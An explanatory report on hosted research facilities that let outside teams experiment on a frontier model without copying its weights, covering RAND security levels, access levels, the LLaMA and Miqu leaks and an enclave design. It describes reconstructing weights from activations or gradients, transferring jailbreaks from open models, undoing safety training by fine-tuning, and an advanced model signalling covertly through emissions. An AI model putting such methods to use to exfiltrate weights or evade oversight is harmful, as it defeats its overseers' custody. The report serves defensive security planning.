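# Secure central facilities that let many outside researchers work on frontier AI models remotely

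## Using model weights without holding a copy

A secure central facility for AI research keeps one copy of an advanced AI model on guarded machines and lets researchers from many organisations run experiments on it remotely, without receiving the model itself. Statistical agencies have long let approved researchers analyse confidential records without taking them away, and national supercomputing centres have served remote users for decades. An AI facility of this kind is meant to let researchers study a model closely without creating more places from which someone could steal it.

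A performer is an organisation, such as a university group, company or institute, that is funded to carry out part of a research programme. The host is the organisation that runs the facility holding the model. Hosted access means running experiments in the host's facility without receiving a copy of the model.

### Why a copy is final

The facility guards the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well. A language model has billions of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights contain nearly everything the model learned, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model and retrain it to remove the restraints its developer put in.

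*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the Californian research organisation RAND, is the main public study of how to protect weights, and it explains why a thief would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

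Model weight files are large. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives 65 billion weights for the largest version of its language model. At two bytes per weight, a common format, they fill about 130 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in under 20 minutes. Frontier models had reached terabytes by 2024, according to RAND, which expected them to keep growing. One terabyte takes a little over two hours on the same connection. Such large transfers are easier to notice or block, but only if someone is monitoring the connection.

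Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but a developer has no similar way to disable a stolen model. The file runs on any suitable computer without contacting the developer, and whoever holds it can copy it at almost no cost. Guarding the remaining copies then no longer keeps the model secret, so its secrecy depends on the holder with the weakest security.

### Twenty performers and one model

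Suppose a funding agency wants 20 funded research teams to experiment on a single frontier model. Some want to watch the model's internal activity while it answers, and others want to retrain it and see what changes. The developer is willing in principle but worried about how this would work in practice. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a similar problem in outside safety testing, where developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators then lack the information they need. The report was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and drew on 39 experts, with support from Google.

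The agency can choose from four arrangements. The last is an ordinary API (application programming interface), the online connection through which any customer sends prompts and gets answers.

| Arrangement | Sites holding the weights | What performers can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy for each performer | 21, counting the developer | Anything | The least careful of 20 organisations sets the level of security |
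| A government-hosted copy | 2 | Whatever the host permits, up to full access to the internals | A second site to protect, which the developer has to trust |
| Remote access at the developer's own site | 1 | Whatever the developer permits, up to full access to the internals | The developer controls research on its own product |
| An ordinary API | 1 | Send prompts, read outputs, sometimes retrain within limits | Too shallow for many experiments |

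Handing out copies is simplest for the researchers, who can work on their own machines with their own tools and without anyone reviewing their code. But the programme would then create 20 additional, less secure copies. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes exploiting such copies, and RAND warns that a copy like this can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

In an opinion piece on security at AI laboratories, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish expected the industry to respond to leaks by offering outsiders only API access. They thought this would be effective against leaks but would ruin the research. They argued that tests based only on outputs tend to be ad hoc and shallow, and that interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a model) is almost impossible without access to gradients, the quantities that indicate how each weight affects the output. How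 much access a given experiment needs, on a scale from outputs only (AL1) to full internals (AL3), is a separate question. An API also leaves some risk of copying, since a customer can train a new model on the old one's answers, a technique called distillation.

That leaves the two middle rows, which are both forms of hosted access but have different hosts. Volkov and colleagues proposed two similar arrangements. One is a secure reading room of the kind that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use, where visitors hand over their phones and belongings at the door and then work freely inside. The other is a locked-down laptop that does little except connect to the company's research system, so that researchers get information only through the screen, no faster than they can read it. A remote facility for 20 performers is closer to the laptop. It has no guarded door, so it must compensate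 with controls on the network and on what the researchers' code may do.

### Two leaks of shared copies

The case against handing out copies rests partly on two incidents, and the record of both is thinner than their fame suggests.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a noncommercial research licence. It decided case by case which applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories could download the weights. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described the model as easily available through a variety of torrents, files that let downloaders share pieces of the data directly with one another, with no central server to shut down. Fortune (2023), quoting Vice, called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

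The dates, the terms of access and the spread of the files are well documented, but the leaker's identity is not. Meta's spokesperson said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could equally describe an approved researcher who passed the files on or an impostor who gained approval by deception. Analytics India Magazine alleged that the leaker had left a personal identifier in the files, which would point to a registered recipient, but the allegation is not enough to identify anyone. Hurel and colleagues classify the case as "accidental exposure", a category they define as having no adversary, and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Inadequate protection is a fair reading, but it is a guess that nobody meant any harm, and the link on 4chan gives some reason to doubt it.

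In June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers run the model in a limited "sandbox" on Meta's side, which would amount to hosted access. The senators acknowledged that having the full model permits research that is harder to do with closed systems.

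The source of the second leak is clearer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown language model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The files held an old model in quantised form, meaning each weight had been rounded to fewer digits so that the model could run on cheaper hardware. They also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy. The watermark did not prevent the posting, and Mensch did not say whether Mistral used it to find the customer.

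Mistral did not try to retract the files. Mensch suggested on the page that the poster "might consider attribution". In the discussion that followed, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, users pointed out that others had already converted the weights back to a fuller format several times. One commenter said the model had gone to "some partners" in this reduced form, but nobody else in the thread backs this up. Volkov and colleagues wrote that reporting suggested a leak through an external evaluation or through product design, but also noted that the recipients were business partners building applications. No auditor or research performer was involved.

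So neither case closely matches a government research programme with contracts and vetted staff, and Volkov and colleagues had to argue that sharing weights for business and sharing them for audits are similar enough to count together. That seems right for the narrow question of custody, because in both cases a developer gave working files to outsiders it had chosen and lost control of them through somebody it could not supervise. Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these two incidents, because the number of organisations that held copies without leaking them is unknown. The damage was also modest. Mistral's chief executive joked about the leak, and Meta launched a successor, Llama 2, the same year. People who worry about leaks from a research programme have in mind models whose misuse would do far more harm.

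### RAND's five security levels

How well a site protects weights depends on who is attacking it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the most capable attacker that a system can probably withstand. From SL3 upwards, its benchmarks also include several independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

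| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers whose attacks have no particular target | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
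| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the 20 performers. RAND states that SL2 does not cover insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The Mistral leak came from an insider. If every performer holds a copy, every performer has to reach SL3 before the programme is protected against its own participants. SL3 requires an insider-threat programme, continuous penetration testing and a security team with experience of advanced attackers. Twenty university groups and small institutes, each on its own budget, probably cannot manage that, though a large company can.

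At SL2, RAND recommends centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, which it calls a prerequisite for many other protections. At SL3, it recommends reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. With 20 performers and only five researchers at each, 100 people outside the developer would have direct access to a copy, already more than the low tens.

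RAND notes that tighter interfaces ease the trade-off between security and productivity, because people can use the weights through software that makes copying them hard. In a central facility, the 100 researchers would work through such software, and only the host's few administrators could access the weights file. RAND wrote this advice for developers protecting their own systems, so applying it to a programme of many organisations is an extension, though a natural one.

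Connecting a facility to the internet limits how secure it can be. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, and did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark keeps weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. A facility that researchers reach over the internet gives up that isolation, so a host that promises SL5 should explain convincingly to its partners how it can meet that level.

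Centralising also protects model weights better than it protects the techniques behind them. Weights are one digital object and can sit on one guarded server, but an insight about how to train a model can be shared in conversation or read from a screen. A researcher with deep access to the internals may learn such insights in the ordinary course of work, and a limit on how much data leaves the building will not stop the researcher from remembering them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels from weights to these techniques, and renames the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 with the same numbering.

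### What the host has to do

A host that takes on the 20 performers has a sequence of jobs, and the early ones constrain the later.

1. Agree with each performer what access each experiment needs, and grant no more than that.
2. Build a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network for the systems that touch the weights, with a hard cap on how much data can leave it. The single copy goes in only after that.
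3. Vet the researchers, and confine the code they bring, since code that can read the weights could also try to copy them.
4. Check results before anyone takes them out.
5. Close each account when the project ends. Hurel and colleagues list access that outlives its authorised period among the risks of letting outsiders in.

Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on how much leakage risk they remove and how much research friction they add. The leakage risk removed is the drop in the chance that the weights leak, and estimating it takes a probability calculation and some uncomfortable guesses. Research friction is the time and money researchers lose to the controls, plus the experiments they never run. Volkov and colleagues left open whether their own secure rooms would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten. Most programmes would accept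 a 20 per cent reduction, but few would accept a tenfold one.

Both quantities also depend on what access the performers would have had otherwise. A central facility is less risky than 20 separate copies but adds friction. It does roughly the reverse when compared with an ordinary API, adding risk by opening the model's internals to outsiders who could previously only send prompts, but letting them run experiments they could not have run before.

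## Choosing the access each experiment needs

A research proposal usually contains a question and a rough method. The host has to work out what the experiment must observe, what it must change and which version of the model it must run on. It then lists the operations the researchers may perform on the model and keeps all others disabled.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to test whether a model panders to its users' politics. A team could pose as conservatives and then as liberals, ask the same questions and compare the answers, which requires only prompts and outputs. Or it could train a small classifier, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the probe can't, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on, which is better evidence about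 how it would behave in conversations the team never tried. But the probe requires access to the model's internals, which the host should grant only if the team needs the stronger conclusion.

Bucknall and Trager (2023) call this "minimally sufficient access" in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. The following list draws mostly on their paper's detailed catalogue of operations.

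### Seven operations and what they expose

Sampling means sending prompts to a model and collecting its outputs, usually thousands at a time with a program. Most tests of what a model can do need little else. But developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate filters that screen prompts and answers, so a team measuring a model's underlying ability may need a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training, with the filters turned off. The team may also need to see the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Sampling exposes the model to distillation, and a helpful-only version would also help anyone who wants to misuse it.

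Token probabilities are the odds the model gives to each possible next token before it picks one. If a model would give a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a team that draws 10,000 samples still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it, whereas a single query returns its probability. Bucknall and Trager found these probabilities particularly important for robustness research, which studies how well models perform under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. However, sharing them can reveal details of the model's architecture. If the last step of a language model turns 8,000 internal numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens, the scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough full lists of scores can work out that figure, which developers often keep secret.

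Interpretability research depends on reading activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes between prompt and answer. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can infer the weights, at least approximately, without much difficulty. In its simplest form, a layer of the model multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a grid of weights *W* to get its outputs, *y* = *Wx*. If the layer has 8,000 inputs, 8,000 sufficiently different pairs of *x* and *y* are enough to solve for every weight in the grid. Each token provides one pair, so about 6,000 words of text would be enough. A host can make this much harder by showing activations from only a few chosen layers, or by returning only the result of a calculation on the activations. Both options also reduce the amount of data leaving the facility, which is useful because activations are bulky and the facility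 limits how much may leave.

Gradients show the effect of small changes in the input or the weights, so researchers use them to search automatically for prompts that make a model fail. Text can't change by small amounts the way an image's pixels can, so for language models gradients only guide the search towards promising substitutions, but this still works better than guessing at random. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Gradients can also reveal the weights. In a toy model that multiplies each input by one weight and adds up the results, the gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. Gradients from real models reveal the weights less directly, but they carry the same kind of risk.

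Changing activations means overwriting some of those intermediate numbers while the model runs. A researcher might set one component to zero to see what the model does without it, or copy activations from one prompt's run into another's. Interpretability researchers use these changes to test whether a component causes a behaviour or only accompanies it. They don't need to see the values they overwrite, so changing activations can reveal less about the weights than reading activations does. It can weaken the model's safeguards, but only during that run.

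Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the researcher chooses. It may use example answers to imitate, rewards for good behaviour, or a custom loss function, the researcher's own formula for what counts as an error. Alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, relies heavily on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning creates new weights without showing anyone the original ones. Casper and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so the new weights may well be more dangerous than the originals.

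Editing or retraining weights directly is the deepest operation. Some interpretability methods need it, for example to test whether a certain group of weights stores a particular fact. Unlike the other operations, it could leave a hidden change that affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, so each project should get its own working copy inside the enclave, which the host deletes when the project ends. Researchers who edit weights often read them too, and reading out all of them amounts to copying the model. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset is unlikely to pose a significant security risk.

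Researchers also need facts about the model, such as how the developer trained it. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned from credible sources that the model had never had such training. Sampling more of the model's outputs would not have revealed the mistake.

### What researchers said they needed

To reach their conclusions, Bucknall and Trager first recorded what kind of access 66 papers on AI safety had used. They began with publications since 2020 from five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and added relevant papers that cited them. They then interviewed 12 researchers of varying seniority from different fields and employers.

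None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability used only an API, while 5 of the 15 papers on evaluation did. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers used fine-tuning. Only one of the 18 papers by academics used a model that the researchers or their institution had built, and 10 used open models, whose weights anyone can download.

Published papers only show what researchers did with the access they had, so the interviews are more informative about what was missing. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access was a main factor in which projects went ahead. One said that "there are certainly entire projects that we might have done" with better access. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which outsiders could not study closely. One interviewee, discussing interpretability, said "you'd need everything".

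One interviewee thought a host could let researchers map where a model handles a piece of information without showing them the exact values inside the model. Another objected that this would still reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. Both could be right, in which case whether the leak is acceptable depends on how much the developer minds revealing its architecture.

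The 2023 study recommended special research APIs with token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and better documentation. It left out access to read and change model internals because that access was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature. The second reason has since weakened. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) cites work on open models in which access to internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed entirely.

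### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues group the operations into three levels, which also cover how much the developer tells outside researchers and how much time they get. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, including chain of thought; helpful-only versions and versions from earlier in training; filters on or off | Standing instructions to the model, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
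| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning on the outsiders' own data, the filters' verdicts | Settings and tool connections, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

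Even AL1 provides more access than an ordinary API, which gives customers no helpful-only version and no way to turn off the filters. It also allows more time than the week or so that, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had with each of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The levels follow wording in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is relevant to whether a developer must grant access.

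The three access levels are useful shorthand, but an agreement that uses them should also list the operations the host will allow. Charnock and colleagues count viewing activations as grey-box access in their general survey but leave it out of what AL2 provides. Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the three levels for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), allow selected activations at AL2. Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as white-box. A team with a contract for "AL2 access" could therefore expect to read activations when the host never meant to allow it.

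Charnock and colleagues define AL3 in a way that does not require giving anyone the weights file, so a central facility could in principle offer it. Hurel and colleagues, however, list the weights under AL3. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its value comes from open models.

### Whether outputs are enough

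Casper and colleagues argue, in more detail than Volkov and colleagues, that testing a model's outputs alone is too shallow. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses are unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour) or unusual ways around the safeguards. Results also depend on how testers word their prompts. A developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the explanations tend not to match how it reached them.

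They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, began as attacks on open models. Researchers used an open model's gradients to find a prompt that worked against it, then tried that prompt on the closed model. An attacker can do this without permission, so an approved researcher who is given only outputs may be no better equipped than the attacker.

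*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, is more favourable to testing models by their outputs. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit, and argues that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, that the same test works on any model whatever its design, and that some of the risks of deeper access do not arise. But it leaves open when an audit needs more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. They also concede that some attacks on language models are competitive without access to internals, and that interpretability methods are still imperfect.

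The access an experiment needs depends largely on whether the team wants to show that a model can do something dangerous, or that it can't or won't. One output in which the model does it is enough to prove the first claim. Even a thousand harmless outputs are weak evidence for the second, and fine-tuning the model or examining its internals can add a good deal. Casper and colleagues argue convincingly for deeper access when testing claims of the second kind, though their paper is better at showing what black-box tests miss than at showing that current white-box tools would find it. Their agreement with other advocates of deeper access isn't independent confirmation, because Bucknall is a co-author of their paper and Casper is a co-author of Charnock's.

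One objection to deeper access is that it reveals more. Charnock and colleagues accept this and say that white-box access carries the most significant security risks, since activations and gradients help a user reconstruct parts of the model, potentially even the weights. Outsiders may also learn how to defeat the safeguards, which would help an attacker who has no access to the weights.

A researcher can use white-box methods without having a copy of the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, in which the researcher can run any procedure on the model, but only indirectly. In their comparison of techniques, it allows everything that full white-box access allows except copying the parameters. For instance, a team could write its experiment on a mock model and send it to the host to run on the real one. A later part of the facility's design has to provide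 the software for this.

This reply is strong against the concern about handing over a file of weights, but weaker against the concern that researchers could reconstruct them. Casper and colleagues say that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, because some harmless-looking combinations of weights and activations would let a researcher rebuild the parameters. They suggest letting the developer object to particular requests and having someone settle disputes. They expect technical, physical and legal safeguards together to reduce the risk of leaks to that of common existing practices, but they offer no measurements to support this.

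### RUSI's ratings of the risks

The fullest attempt to match types of access with types of risk is the Access–Risk Matrix in the RUSI study. Hurel and colleagues developed it with 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government, civil society and the security industry, through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project and has a stake in its findings because outsiders want to test Google's models, though the study states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

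The matrix has a row for each of eight types of access: prompting, reading internals, changing internals, configuration, training data, evaluation data, the model's tools and surroundings, and the computers it runs on. Its columns cover seven categories of risk, plus weaponisation (using the model to cause real harm) as a possible outcome. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, "medium" means it meaningfully helps, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings below are for the three types of access that matter most to a research programme.

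| Risk | Prompts and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including by distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough of the developer's methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation: altering the model so that it behaves differently | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
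| Jailbreak: getting past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise: an attacker obtains a researcher's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: access outlives its authorised period and an adversary exploits it | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest type of access overall and that prompting and evaluation data are the least risky, though no type is free of risk. They rate access to training data as high-risk for capability reconstruction, and access to the computers as high-risk for both stolen logins and lingering access.

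They describe the ratings as "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and open to change with the context. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and companies disclose few incidents to check them against. The ratings express how much a type of access would contribute to an attack, not how likely a leak is.

The matrix puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row, and that row's high rating for theft reflects the danger that someone takes the weights directly. A researcher who sees a few layers' activations through the host's software presumably poses less risk. The matrix also leaves the cell for lingering access to internals blank, which looks like a gap, since an old account that can still read activations would plainly be useful to an attacker. According to the study's own discussion, stolen logins and lingering access amplify threats across every type of access.

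### Three proposals

Suppose three of the 20 performers submit proposals to the host. One wants to measure how often the model completes a set of simulated hacking tasks. Another wants to find out whether the model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, and whether it uses that distinction when it answers. The third wants to know whether fine-tuning on harmless legal documents makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

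| Operation | Hacking tasks | True and false statements | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Helpful-only version, filters off, chain of thought visible | Ordinary version | Ordinary version before and after fine-tuning, filters off |
| Token probabilities | No | No | No |
| Reading activations | No | Selected layers; the host returns the probe and its accuracy | No |
| Gradients | No | No | No |
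| Changing activations | No | Same layers only | No |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | On the team's own data |
| Editing weights | No | No | No |
| Nearest level | AL1 | A small part of AL3 | AL2 |

The hacking team also asks for token probabilities so that it can use fewer runs, but the host declines. Success on these tasks depends on a long series of actions rather than a single word, so the probabilities would help little, and sampling alone is affordable. If the model succeeds in about one run in ten, 900 runs measure the rate to within two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The helpful-only version is the sensitive part of this grant, even though it falls under AL1, so the host also keeps the team's transcripts inside the facility.

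The team studying true and false statements initially asked for all activations and the weights, but it doesn't need them for this question. The host can train the team's probe next to the model and return only the probe, which for a layer of 8,000 numbers may be little more than 8,000 numbers long. The team then suppresses the pattern the probe found and checks whether the answers change. A team that did not yet know what it was looking for would have a stronger case for browsing the raw activations. The host could ask it to explore on an open model first and return with a more specific request, though this would take longer and the two models might differ.

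The host trains the model on the legal documents and keeps each new version in the enclave until the project ends. The team starts from the ordinary model, because a helpful-only one has no refusals to lose, and switches the filters off so that any refusal comes from the model itself. It also needs to know which training method the host used to compare its results with other people's. Bucknall and Trager think this information need not be very sensitive, since it reveals how the host fine-tuned the model and not necessarily how the developer built it.

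The list may have to change during a project. If the model fails nearly all the hacking tasks, the team may want to report that it lacks the ability, but sampling is weak evidence for that. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks would show whether it already had the ability and needed only a little training to bring it out. The host can allow fine-tuning on a separate copy for a fixed period, without moving the team up to AL2 and giving it all the other access that level includes.

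## Building the boundary around the weights

Once the host knows what each experiment must do to the model, it can decide which machines need the weights and how to separate them from everything else. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed public design in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level. Government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from AI companies contributed. The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare.

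The draft is meant to counter a state operation comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is an AI company close to automating its own research, so applying it to a facility for 20 outside performers takes some interpretation.

### The weight enclave

The weight enclave, at the centre, holds every system that needs direct access to the weights. These include systems for training, fine-tuning, interpretability work and inference (running the finished model to answer prompts). Everything else, including less risky models, stays outside.

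Machines in the enclave run only programs on an approved list. Before a program goes on the list, the host tests it and adds a cryptographic signature. The accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic, check the signature before running the program and reject it if somebody has altered it. This stops an intruder from simply starting a program that copies the weights. It also slows research, because the draft forbids interactive coding inside the enclave. Researchers can't work there by changing a line of code, looking at the result and trying again.

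Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. A host may run several enclaves at different sites but may not connect them directly over a network. Someone has to carry any data beyond the egress limit (the hard cap on what can leave an enclave) between them on encrypted drives. This keeps bulk copies of the weights off long-distance lines, where a state could intercept them. The rule is a serious problem for a company that wants to train one model across several sites, but it hardly matters to a research programme that keeps one copy in one place.

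The enclave's racks also need metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that reveal something about the data it handles. RAND reports that many experts think nobody could steal a full set of weights this way, because the files are so large and the signals carry so little data. But a thief could still pick up a decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long, and would then need only a copy of the encrypted file. Thiergart and colleagues also raise the possibility that an advanced model could vary these signals on purpose to communicate.

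### The isolated network around it

The enclave sits inside a larger network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Researchers do most of their work in this outer part. They can run code there that hasn't had a full human review, as long as it stays in a confined machine with few privileges. Their code can send prompts to the model across the enclave's boundary and receive answers, but it can't access the weights.

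The three teams' proposals would therefore run in different places. The hacking team's simulated targets and scoring scripts can stay in the outer network and call the model from there. The true-and-false team's probe and the legal-documents team's fine-tuning need the weights, so both have to run inside the enclave as signed code.

Outside data, such as the legal documents, first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review whatever the software flags. Without this step, an attacker who could not get into the building might plant instructions in a dataset and wait for a researcher to bring it in.

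The outer network can extend to other sites, including city offices far from the data centre. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. When traffic from a weight enclave leaves the secured rooms, the draft requires it to travel through hardened conduit with alarms, even after encryption. The usual American standard for rooms that handle intelligence secrets requires this only for unencrypted traffic.

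Attackers can still reach a network that has been cut off from the internet. RAND cites a count of 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to get into isolated networks. All 17 had suspected links to states. RAND also describes a less technical method, in which an attacker disrupts an important service and hopes that staff hurrying to fix it will plug an outside device into a system that should have none. The boundary therefore includes rules about who may do what to the machines.

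### Secured rooms and two-person rules

Every machine on the network, and every place where someone can use it, has to be in what Thiergart and colleagues call a Red Zone. This is a room or building that meets a suitable subset of the American standards for handling intelligence secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them. Soundproofing prevents eavesdropping, while shielding and separate power equipment keep signals from escaping through the air or the power lines. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind someone with a pass. Guards have to respond to an intrusion alarm within 15 minutes, or within five if protected material is outside locked containers.

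Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only holders of the draft's highest clearance may enter without an escort, and a cleared person must accompany everyone else continuously and log what they do. Commands that affect the weights or their keys need approval from two people, at least one of them a designated custodian. These rules make it much harder for an attacker to succeed by bribing or blackmailing one employee, but they are less effective against two employees working together.

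### Why a campus office cannot connect

Under this design, a performer can't connect to the facility from an ordinary campus office, even over an encrypted connection. The draft requires any system with network access to protected information to be in a Red Zone, and that includes the researcher's terminal. "Remote access" at SL5 can therefore only mean working from another secured room away from the data centre.

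Thiergart (2025) explained in her May talk, *Security*, that the design allows distant offices because AI companies would find it extremely hard to get their best engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. A company can deal with this by securing one office in San Francisco, but the choice is harder for a programme with 20 performers in 20 places.

Each performer could build its own secured room, but few universities have a windowless room with guards a few minutes away. If all 20 rooms were open at once, the two-person rule would require at least 40 authorised people. Five shared regional rooms would need ten people, though many researchers would have to travel to them. In either case, a researcher without the highest clearance could work only under escort. The draft describes that clearance as being for custodians of the weights, so giving it to every graduate student would defeat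 its purpose.

The remaining option is to give up the live connection. A researcher could write an experiment at an ordinary desk and submit the code to the host, which would run it and check the result before returning it. This would work well for the hacking team, which knows what it wants to measure, but poorly for a team exploring the model's internals, which has to see each result before deciding what to look at next.

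A secured terminal room protects research techniques as well as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that guarding those techniques against highly capable states could likewise require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work.

### Hardened laptops at a lower level

A programme that doesn't expect a top-priority attack by a major state can let researchers connect from their own offices, for example on the locked-down laptops that Volkov and colleagues proposed in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*. These laptops have no USB port, printer connection or video output, and they connect to the research system through an encrypted tunnel.

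Volkov and colleagues call this a softer measure than a secure room and do not assign it one of RAND's levels. The level in the last row of the table is therefore a judgement based on RAND's definitions.

| | SL5 draft | Hardened laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers work | In a secured room with another authorised person present | Wherever the host permits |
| Connection | Isolated network, with two encryption devices on each link between sites | Encrypted tunnel, which may cross the internet |
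| Easiest way to take data from the desk | Memory, since phones and cameras are banned | Photographing the screen |
| Cost to a performer | A secured room, or travel to one | A laptop and its administration |
| Plausible level | SL5, if the draft's open questions have good answers | SL3, or possibly SL4 with more protection around the weights |

The safest assumption for the host is that an attacker will eventually control the laptop. Malicious software on it can record everything that comes through the tunnel at full speed, much faster than a person could read it. The host's server should therefore send only the picture on the screen, and should limit how much of that it sends.

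Such a facility can still use the inner half of the SL5 design. Laptops would connect only to the outer network, not to the weight enclave, which would still run only approved code and limit outgoing data. An attacker who got in through a laptop would still have to breach the enclave to reach the weights. For a research programme, this combination looks more practical than full SL5, if the developer accepts the lower security level for the model.

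RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different compromise, which keeps the high level of security but gives up flexibility. Its facilities would only run finished models, with fixed software and limited connections. They would use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most critical components behave correctly. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. It now argues that such a facility could achieve it with proven technology, but its next recommended steps are detailed design and prototyping, so the claim still needs a working example. The hacking team could perhaps use such a site, but the other two teams could not, because they need to run their own code on the model's internals or retrain it.

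### Confidential computing, step by step

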